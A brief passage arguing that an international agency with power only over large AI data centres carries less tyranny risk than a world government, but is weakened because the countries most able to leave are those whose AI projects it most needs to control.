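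An international agency with power over a single technology would carry less risk of tyranny than a world government. If it could inspect and close large data centres but had no army and no control over other laws, its members could still resist it or leave. That would also be its main weakness, because the countries most able to leave are the ones whose AI projects it would most need to control.
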